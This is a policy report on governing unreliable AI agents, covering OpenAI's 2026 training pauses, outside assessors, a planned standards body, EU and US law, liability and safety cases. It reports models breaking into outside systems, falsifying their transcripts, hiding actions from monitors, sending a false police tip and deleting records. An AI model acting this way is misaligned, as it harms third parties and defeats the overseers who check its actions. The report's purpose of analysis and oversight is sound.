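OpenAI has already adopted one rule of this kind for its monitoring. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a possible problem. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol.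 In July, by comparison, OpenAI's alert came eight days after the Hugging Face break-in began. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, a substantial increase for a company that is short of computing power.

### Training pauses

OpenAI stopped several kinds of internal work in 2026, though most of it did not involve a product about to go on sale.

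| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Employees' access to a long-running model | Misbehaviour that earlier tests had missed | Limited access returned after new tests and a new monitor |
| After the July break-in | Use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI let individual workloads resume after assessing them |
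| August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in and Astra's cyber capability | Training resumed after two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | The run started on 28 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Training resumed after a security overhaul |

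OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" in August to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. Some work on Astra stayed on hold longer because its computing environment still fell short. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, "as long as it takes to get there". The upgrades needed to meet the standards took a lot of engineering and delayed research.

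But OpenAI had not fixed everything. About three weeks after it started the large run, a configuration error gave another model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

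These pauses are evidence of restraint, because they delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI will act before something goes wrong. The main exception is the pause in some of the work on Astra's cyber capability, which OpenAI made because of a test result. The other pauses came after a model had misbehaved, and OpenAI alone decided when each one should end.

A pause in training also has little immediate effect on customers. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had stopped, and the company released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it dropped Astra, during the September pause. A regulator asking whether OpenAI delays releases could learn more from the one model it withheld than from all its training pauses.

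### Why restraint may not last

The companies that write these policies can also change them. At the end of 2025, METR listed Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause. One argument for this is that a company should promise only what it will do. But anyone who relied on the pledge had no say in its removal.

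When developers compete, whether one holds back a model depends on whether it is ahead. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI caught up first. He reasoned that Anthropic could wait because it had the better model. By the same reasoning, a company that is behind can't, and it may be more tempted to release a model that did badly in testing. He also asked Anthropic not to announce the delay, because competitors that agree to hold back products may face antitrust trouble.

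A company can also be careful and still have the wrong priorities. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, thinks OpenAI starts by assuming that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise the incidents. He would start by requiring a guarantee that the training won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and he considers any difficulty in giving that guarantee to be OpenAI's problem. Under Heelan's rule, the August pause should probably have lasted until OpenAI could show that no model would get out. That might have taken a very long time, but Hugging Face would have had a better claim to be consulted about the risk.

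Restraint also depends on employees who are willing to object. Researchers' concerns led to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they claim OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, and warn that their former colleagues may now be afraid to speak.

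OpenAI denies this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Balesni replied that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Outsiders can't judge who is right, because the evidence is confidential. But even if OpenAI is right, the remaining researchers have good reason to be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators, which will make the company's decisions harder to check.

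### Evaluators inside the company

Supporters of developers' restraint reply that outsiders could watch developers make these decisions if they had the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman promised in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with its first four assessors, whose work thezvi describes.

Apollo Research will examine whether models were rewarded in training for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use and whether monitors would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's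 own researchers.

Apollo's terms are fairly good. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom, since it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That could be a serious gap, because OpenAI may still use a model internally after withholding it from the public.

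None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi also objects that they cannot read the company's Slack messages, work on short engagements and can talk to only a limited set of people. All three dismissed researchers see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalls that in his last week he heard auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

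It is still only a first phase, and OpenAI did sign the contracts it had promised in October, when critics feared it would abandon them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment early in 2027, which would last about eight weeks and cover how test results affect release decisions. This part of the plan bears most directly on whether developers act on their own evidence, but they have not yet committed to it.

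### A common standard

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that could make their promises easier to compare. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September. The companies are basing it on the body that oversees American brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It does not seem to have launched by late November.

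*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of the plan. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would also test models itself. The US government already has a testing centre, but some of SAFA's planners doubt that the centre has enough resources.

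The companies first wanted to build a regulatory framework with the government. The White House drafted an order to create a public-private body, but dropped the effort after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The administration then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

A common pass mark for honesty or scope would prevent a company from choosing a standard that its newest model happens to meet. It would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding a model back, since rivals with similar results would have to do the same. It is less clear whether SAFA could enforce this. American brokers who deal with the public generally must join their self-regulatory body to do business, and a government agency supervises that body. If the founders carry out the plan as reported, SAFA would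 have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision.

Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to join the proposed AI safety body at first. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Critics worry that three of the biggest companies could write rules that keep smaller competitors out. A person who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation without solving the problem.

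### A record of decisions

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can hold back a model because of its own tests, but one case is very little evidence of how often developers do so. Suppose a developer has the same probability, h, of withholding each model that fails its tests, and outsiders see n such models, all withheld. The chance of that is hⁿ, so the lower 95% confidence bound on h is 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 5% after one case and 74% after ten, and it takes 29 cases to reach 90%.

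The public usually hears about a failing model only when the company withholds it, so the known cases can make developers look more cautious than they are. If OpenAI had released a different model after equally bad results, nobody outside the company might know. A useful record would therefore have to list every model that reached final testing, including those released, and an outside evaluator would have to confirm that none was missing.

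The developer would write down each model's pass marks before testing began, then record the results, who recommended what, who made the decision and whether anyone disagreed. It would also note what it stood to lose by delaying, for instance whether a rival had a better model or an important customer was waiting. Some of this could stay confidential for a while, as long as the evaluator could read it and publish an overall judgment.

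OpenAI could soon provide a small first piece of evidence. If it builds another model on the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, it could publish both models' scores on the honesty and scope tests, along with the scores it had required. A clear improvement on the same tests would suggest that the company used the delay to fix the problem. If OpenAI had changed the required scores, or if it had replaced the tests without explaining why, the delay would look more like a change of schedule.

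The most informative cases will be those in which withholding a model is expensive and the expected harm falls on people who are not customers. If several developers withheld models in such cases over several years, and outside reviewers verified the record, regulators could reasonably leave more of these decisions to developers. If a developer released a model that had fallen short of a test's pass mark set in advance, and the model then did the kind of harm predicted from the test to people who were not customers, that release should outweigh many voluntary pauses as evidence.

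## What the law lets regulators demand, learn and stop

No American AI law required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and none would have let an official stop the company from releasing it. A government worried about unreliable agents needs the power to see evidence before a release, learn of failures afterwards, and restrict or withdraw a model. The European Union has all of these powers over the most capable models. Three American states have the first two in part. The federal government has mostly promises from companies, although Congress is considering several bills. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

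| Regime | Evidence before release | Reports of incidents | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Tests and risk assessment, with documents for the AI Office | Without undue delay | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Assessment of accuracy, robustness and human oversight | Usually within 15 days | National authorities can order withdrawal | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
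| California SB 53 | Published safety framework and transparency report | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None, only fines | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | None, only fines | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | None, only fines | From January 2027 |
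| White House accord | Companies' own controls and an external auditor | No legal duty | None | Voluntary, since September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework, transparency report, audits, and continuous outside assessment of the largest developers | To the Commerce Department | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days | A bill |

### Evidence before release

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that frontier models passed years ago. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, and keep documents for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand those documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,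 whichever is higher. But developers do not need anyone's approval to release a model, so the Commission may not look at the evidence until the model is on sale.

Developers also have a lot of say in what they measure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, sorts models into three tiers by loss-of-control risk. A model reaches the second tier when it roughly matches a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection. An agent that often pays the wrong refund and does nothing to hide it would stay in the first tier, because the tiers depend on what a model can do, not how often it fails.

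The Act's rules for high-risk uses come closer to addressing reliability, since they require accuracy, robustness and human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that changes prescriptions might well fall into the second group. The shop's refund agent, the coding agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database and the browser agent that bought eggs would probably fall into neither.

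Where the rules do apply, Gardhouse and Oueslati doubt that they fit agents. To apply a rule about accuracy, someone must be able to say whether an output is correct. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and several allocations might be defensible. Gardhouse and Oueslati think robustness is a more promising requirement, but the Act concentrates on technical redundancy, such as backup systems. It does much less about an agent whose objective gradually shifts, or one that breaks down only after long use.

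This argument is convincing for open-ended work but much less so for routine work. Refunding $400 instead of $40 is wrong, and a regulator could ask how often an agent does it. Even for housing, a regulator could test an agent's consistency as Rabanser and colleagues did, by having it decide the same case five times, without settling which decision is best. The people writing the Act's technical standards could therefore fix part of the problem without new legislation. Those standards were already behind schedule when Gardhouse and Oueslati asked for them to cover agents explicitly.

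They also object that the Act's list of attacks includes familiar ones, such as corrupted training data, but omits prompt injection. However, the list does cover "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and a court could reasonably count a hidden instruction as one. Their criticism of the Act's stop button is harder to answer. Under Article 14, a person should be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state. But halting an agent after it has sent $400 does not bring the money back, so a safe state exists only if the deployer has created one, for example by holding each payment for a day.

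American states mainly ask developers to publish what they are doing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model. The report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the California Legislature. These summaries are useful because the Hugging Face break-in came from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

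SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an agent refunds $400 instead of $40, the shop loses $360. It would take about 2.8 million such mistakes, all counted as a single incident, to reach $1 billion. A developer can therefore comply fully with SB 53 without measuring how often its agent gets a refund wrong.

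New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. Illinois goes further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Developers that break the law face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

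Audits depend on skilled auditors, and few people have experience of auditing frontier models. Two California bills are meant to address this. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September, in a post by its head of global affairs (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). SB 813 would help people choose an assessor, but it does not set a safety level that models must reach.

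Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. They promised to set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed on the following dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, and the companies "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

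These controls address the right problem, since most of the serious incidents of 2026 involved models entering systems they were not supposed to access. But each company chooses its own auditor, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing the deadlines.

### Hearing about failures

The American reporting laws differ most visibly in their deadlines. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition of an incident matters more. In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, would not count on that ground.

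SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The small falsifications in the OpenAI agents' records might qualify, but a company's lawyers could easily argue that they don't. Illinois and New York closely follow California's definitions, so their shorter deadlines probably apply to the same few events.

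Pending federal bills differ in which incidents they cover. The FRONTIER Act would make loss of control reportable even without an injury, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

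A deadline also has no effect until somebody notices the failure. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, so a 72-hour rule would barely have shortened the delay. Lehane suggests a more useful rule that would require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work.

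In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the code of practice calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Their reporting duties are less clear for models they have never put on the European market. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but because of the postponement it applies to little for now. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident and that it happens all at once. When pricing algorithms at German petrol stations began reacting to each other, prices rose although nobody had arranged it. If customers'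 agents shared tricks for getting refunds from a shop, it is unclear who would have to report it. The draft also gave users and researchers no clear way to report incidents themselves. California's law is better on this point because it requires a reporting channel for the public.

The White House has asked for much faster reporting than any of these laws require. Its Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy, started work in October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip and the visa applications, the Force demanded immediate and full transparency towards the public and everyone affected, and compensation for any harm. It told all AI companies to disclose incidents promptly and warned that it would not tolerate delay. But as TVN24 reports, the Force's statement mentioned no penalty or means of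 enforcement.

On 20 October NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that term. The NSA (2026) defines a control incident as an agent taking a significant action with real-world effects outside the user's intent. This is the most useful official definition so far for unreliable agents because it covers harms short of death, such as a deleted database or a false police tip. Unfortunately, the practices are voluntary (Townsend, 2026).

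None of these regimes mainly serves the people whose systems an agent has entered. OpenAI wants the law to require prompt written notice to an organisation when a model under development or evaluation bypasses the organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. That would have covered Hugging Face but not the Philadelphia police, because Claude sent the false tip through an ordinary public form.

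Governments can find out little without such a duty. The State Department learned from Anthropic that a model had filed 20 visa applications. TVN24 also mentions OpenAI break-ins at Australian government sites, but under the American state laws, reports go to state agencies, and California's provision for sharing them further covers only other American officials. A foreign government can search its own logs and may learn what an intruder took, but the model's instructions, its reasoning and the list of its other targets are on the developer's computers.

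### Stopping a model

The European Commission has the broadest power to stop a model. If it considers this necessary, it can require a developer to restrict a model or to withdraw or recall it from the market, and can fine the developer for refusing. This power is only a few months old, and it would do little about a model being tested in California, because taking a model off the European market does not stop the developer from running it elsewhere.

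Several American proposals would create a similar power, but only for extreme danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that ignored the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day. Here too, a catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below these thresholds, so the Secretary could have issued an order only by arguing that a future incident might reach them.

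Anthropic's draft bill would make stopping a model harder. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The danger would have to be foreseeable, near-term and about as large as the FRONTIER Act requires. That sounds almost impossible to prove in advance, although a government lawyer could cite Amodei's forecast of the damage a group of agents might do.

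In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). How much the draft would help with unreliable agents depends on what counts as unsafe.

Congress may well change all these proposals. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The original bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)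 that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Who pays for the damage

When the shop's agent refunds too much, the shop loses the money. If the agent promises a customer something the shop never meant to offer, the shop may have to honour it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly answered the passenger's question about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

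The shop could try to recover its loss from the developer, but it has usually given up most of that right by contract. Developers' standard terms typically disclaim any guarantee about what a model will do and cap liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the shop pays $3,000 a year for the model and the agent pays out $50,000 in wrong refunds over one weekend. The shop would recover at most $3,000, even if the fault was in the model. A small shop can't negotiate better terms the way a large bank can.

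This division is reasonable where the shop gave the agent more access than it needed, but less reasonable where only the developer can repair a fault in the model, because the developer then bears little of the cost of leaving it unrepaired. Insurance could spread the loss, but insurers dislike claims that all arrive at once, as they would if the same model failed in thousands of shops. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley were looking to exclude such systemic AI liabilities.

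Outsiders have no contract, so the cap does not apply to them, but they have more to prove. Hugging Face would generally have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its loss. The American anti-hacking statute lets some victims sue, but it requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when no person ordered the break-in. Crowell & Moring describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue the operators and developers of agents over hacking incidents.

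The White House accord may have more effect in court than as regulation. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If six large companies hire outside auditors and a seventh does not, a victim's lawyer will ask the seventh why it didn't.

A new directive will make European product liability law somewhat stricter for software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged private property and lost personal data without proving negligence, though they must still show that the product was defective. Businesses cannot claim under it, so it would not help the shop or a company in Hugging Face's position.

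### The case for mandatory rules

OpenAI now argues for mandatory federal rules that it would have to obey. Lehane writes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and that independent checks and standards set by democratic governments should replace this. He wants common testing and assessment requirements for the few companies with the most capable models, and shared rules on when development should slow or stop.

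Lehane does not go as far as asking for a regulator to approve each release. His rules would also be based on capability, which suits risks like cyberattacks and biological weapons better than everyday errors like wrong refunds. A mediocre agent that loses customers' records could fall outside the rules because it is not capable enough.

Critics worry about delay. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a three-month review of each model would have fallen behind almost immediately. It would also have kept useful models from people who defend computer networks, and OpenAI thinks these defenders have only a limited time to prepare before dangerous capabilities spread.

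Regulators could reduce the delay by reviewing only new or substantially modified models, the same models for which the state laws and the FRONTIER Act require a transparency report. But a rule for agents would also have to count a major change in permissions or supervision, such as the new default settings in Claude Code, as a modification.

Officials may also lack the expertise or resources to judge the evidence, as some planners of the industry's standards body fear. Britain's AISI, whose tests exposed Astra's supply-chain attacks, shows that a government team can do this, but the government has to fund the team and give it access to models. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both rely on outside evaluators that the government licenses or registers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own evaluators, who might hesitate to upset an important client.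 Congress's audit office would report every year on whether these evaluators remain independent.

Regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, is a real danger, but people often look for it in the wrong place. The main American proposals exempt small developers, so they are unlikely to overwhelm start-ups with paperwork. It is more worrying that Anthropic's draft would bar every federal agency except one from suspending a model and would override some state laws. Involving a judge is reasonable, since an administration could otherwise use an emergency power to punish a company it dislikes. But a company that drafts the conditions for stopping its own models has an interest in making them hard to meet.

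The present administration has also opposed rules much milder than pre-release approval. In February the White House told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate.

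On balance, the objections are stronger against requiring a licence for every release than against requiring developers to provide evidence. Requiring a developer to test an agent and show the results to someone competent adds little delay if the developer was going to test it anyway. A licence makes more sense for agents that can do serious and lasting harm in ordinary use, such as those that change prescriptions, because a wrong dose can injure a patient before any regulator hears about it.

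### Powers missing for unreliable agents

Regulators can ask developers a lot about catastrophes but very little about severe failures short of catastrophe. No American regime in the table requires a developer to state how often its agent deletes records, exceeds its authority or misreports its work. The EU's high-risk rules could eventually produce such figures for some uses, though not for shopping or most coding. To learn these rates, a regulator would need the power to ask for them by type of task and to check them against the developer's records.

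Reporting rules have the same gap. Road safety offers a better model than the 50-casualty threshold. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, including many in which nobody was hurt. An equivalent rule for agents would cover serious overreach and irreversible losses, whether they happened in a product or a test. It would also require some measure of how much work the agents had done, because a heavily used agent can have more incidents than others without being more dangerous.

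The gap in powers to stop a model is less obvious. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is so disruptive that a regulator will hesitate to do it over anything short of a disaster, and most of the American proposals would allow it only in a disaster. Most agent failures call for a smaller order, such as cutting off access to payment systems, restoring a confirmation step or keeping the agent out of hospitals until its developer has fixed a fault. When Operator bought the eggs, for example, the sensible order would have been to switch off purchases until the confirmation step worked again. The Commission's power to restrict a model might cover such orders, but it exists to deal with systemic risk.

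## What evidence a broad release would need

If regulators gain the power to demand evidence before a release, they will still have to decide what to ask for. Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that reads a firm's invoices and emails, then adds, corrects and deletes entries in its database of orders, customers and payments. Thousands of firms would use the agent, with nobody checking each change. The developer would have to argue that this is acceptable, in enough detail for other people to find weak points in the argument, because a regulator could not judge it from a benchmark score.

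### How a safety case works

Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case begins with a claim about a particular use, because "the agent is safe" is too vague to test. The developer of the records agent might claim that it causes no more than two severe failures per million sessions when firms with daily backups use it for orders and invoices. A failure counts as severe if a firm loses or corrupts records and cannot restore them within a day. The claim does not cover hospital records or firms without backups.

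The developer then divides the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true. The first is that the agent rarely attempts a destructive change nobody asked for. The second is that when it does, a monitor or a backup prevents lasting loss. The third is that if those safeguards fail, the developer finds out and stops the agent before many other firms suffer the same loss. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as repeated tests, planted errors or timed drills. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom and the reasoning in between.

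The reasoning that connects evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline for omitting it between the evidence and the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. For the records agent, 10,000 clean tests support the developer's claim only if the test invoices resemble real ones, and the developer has to explain why they do.

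The developer also records its doubts, such as that most of the test invoices were in English or that the monitor runs on the same model as the agent. Some risk will remain, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it. Under a principle common in British safety regulation, the owner should keep reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

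### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published guidelines for using this method on 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

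The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. People and agents would check the training tasks and repair any that reward cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade the monitors that read that reasoning. Developers would store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, a sensible precaution after the July break-in, when investigators found falsified passages.

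The rules about who reviews the case may matter more. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜淑情, reports that someone from another team must look for weaknesses in the case, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run. The company was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

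Zvi Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds the only veto. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but thinks it would be far better than current practice.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model inside the company or by customers. A developer could follow them all and show that its model will not escape during training, and still not know whether the finished agent will delete the wrong customer's records. OpenAI also reviews its models before each stage of release, but it does not appear to have published a full safety case for a product.

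### What safety engineers object to

The earlier proposals that Feakins and colleagues discuss have the opposite gap. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer could make, including that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, but it concentrates on whether to deploy a finished system. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

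The records agent's history could matter in the same way. Suppose its training rewarded it for clearing a list of duplicate entries quickly. Deleting doubtful entries would speed up the work, so a reviewer who knew about the reward would test for wrong deletions first. But developers understand far less about how a training decision affects a model than engineers understand about how a design decision affects a wing, so a safety case for an agent will have to rely more on tests than one for an aircraft does.

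Feakins and colleagues also oppose making separate safety cases for different stages of a model's life, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. By that standard, a safety case that covers only training or only deployment is incomplete.

The other main complaint from Feakins and colleagues is about which harms count. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies the term "severe harm" only to events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A firm's loss of five years of invoices falls far short of both definitions. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions, and who decides.

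Safety engineers usually start by listing the ways a system could cause harm. They keep the list in a hazard log and assign someone to deal with each entry. A log for the records agent might include merging two customers who have the same name, obeying an instruction hidden in an invoice, and repeating a deletion after an unclear error message.

### A file for one agent

The evidence behind the records agent's safety case could fit into a file with seven parts.

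| Evidence | What the developer can produce | What a regulator could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in repeated runs | Results for each task over many runs, with reworded requests and failing tools | Rerun a random sample, and add tasks the developer has not seen |
| Severity of failures | Every known failure, with the records lost and the time needed to restore them | Grade a sample of the logs by hand |
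| Staying within scope | Results when a rule or a lock blocks the task, under both vague and clear instructions | Try barriers of its own |
| Pilot results | All sessions, all failures, and every harmful action that a safeguard stopped | Compare the total with billing records and question customers |
| Past incidents | The cause, the repair, and reruns from before and after it | Repeat the reruns, and look for incidents missing from the list |
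| Independent check | The assessor's report and terms of access | Interview the assessor about what it could not see |
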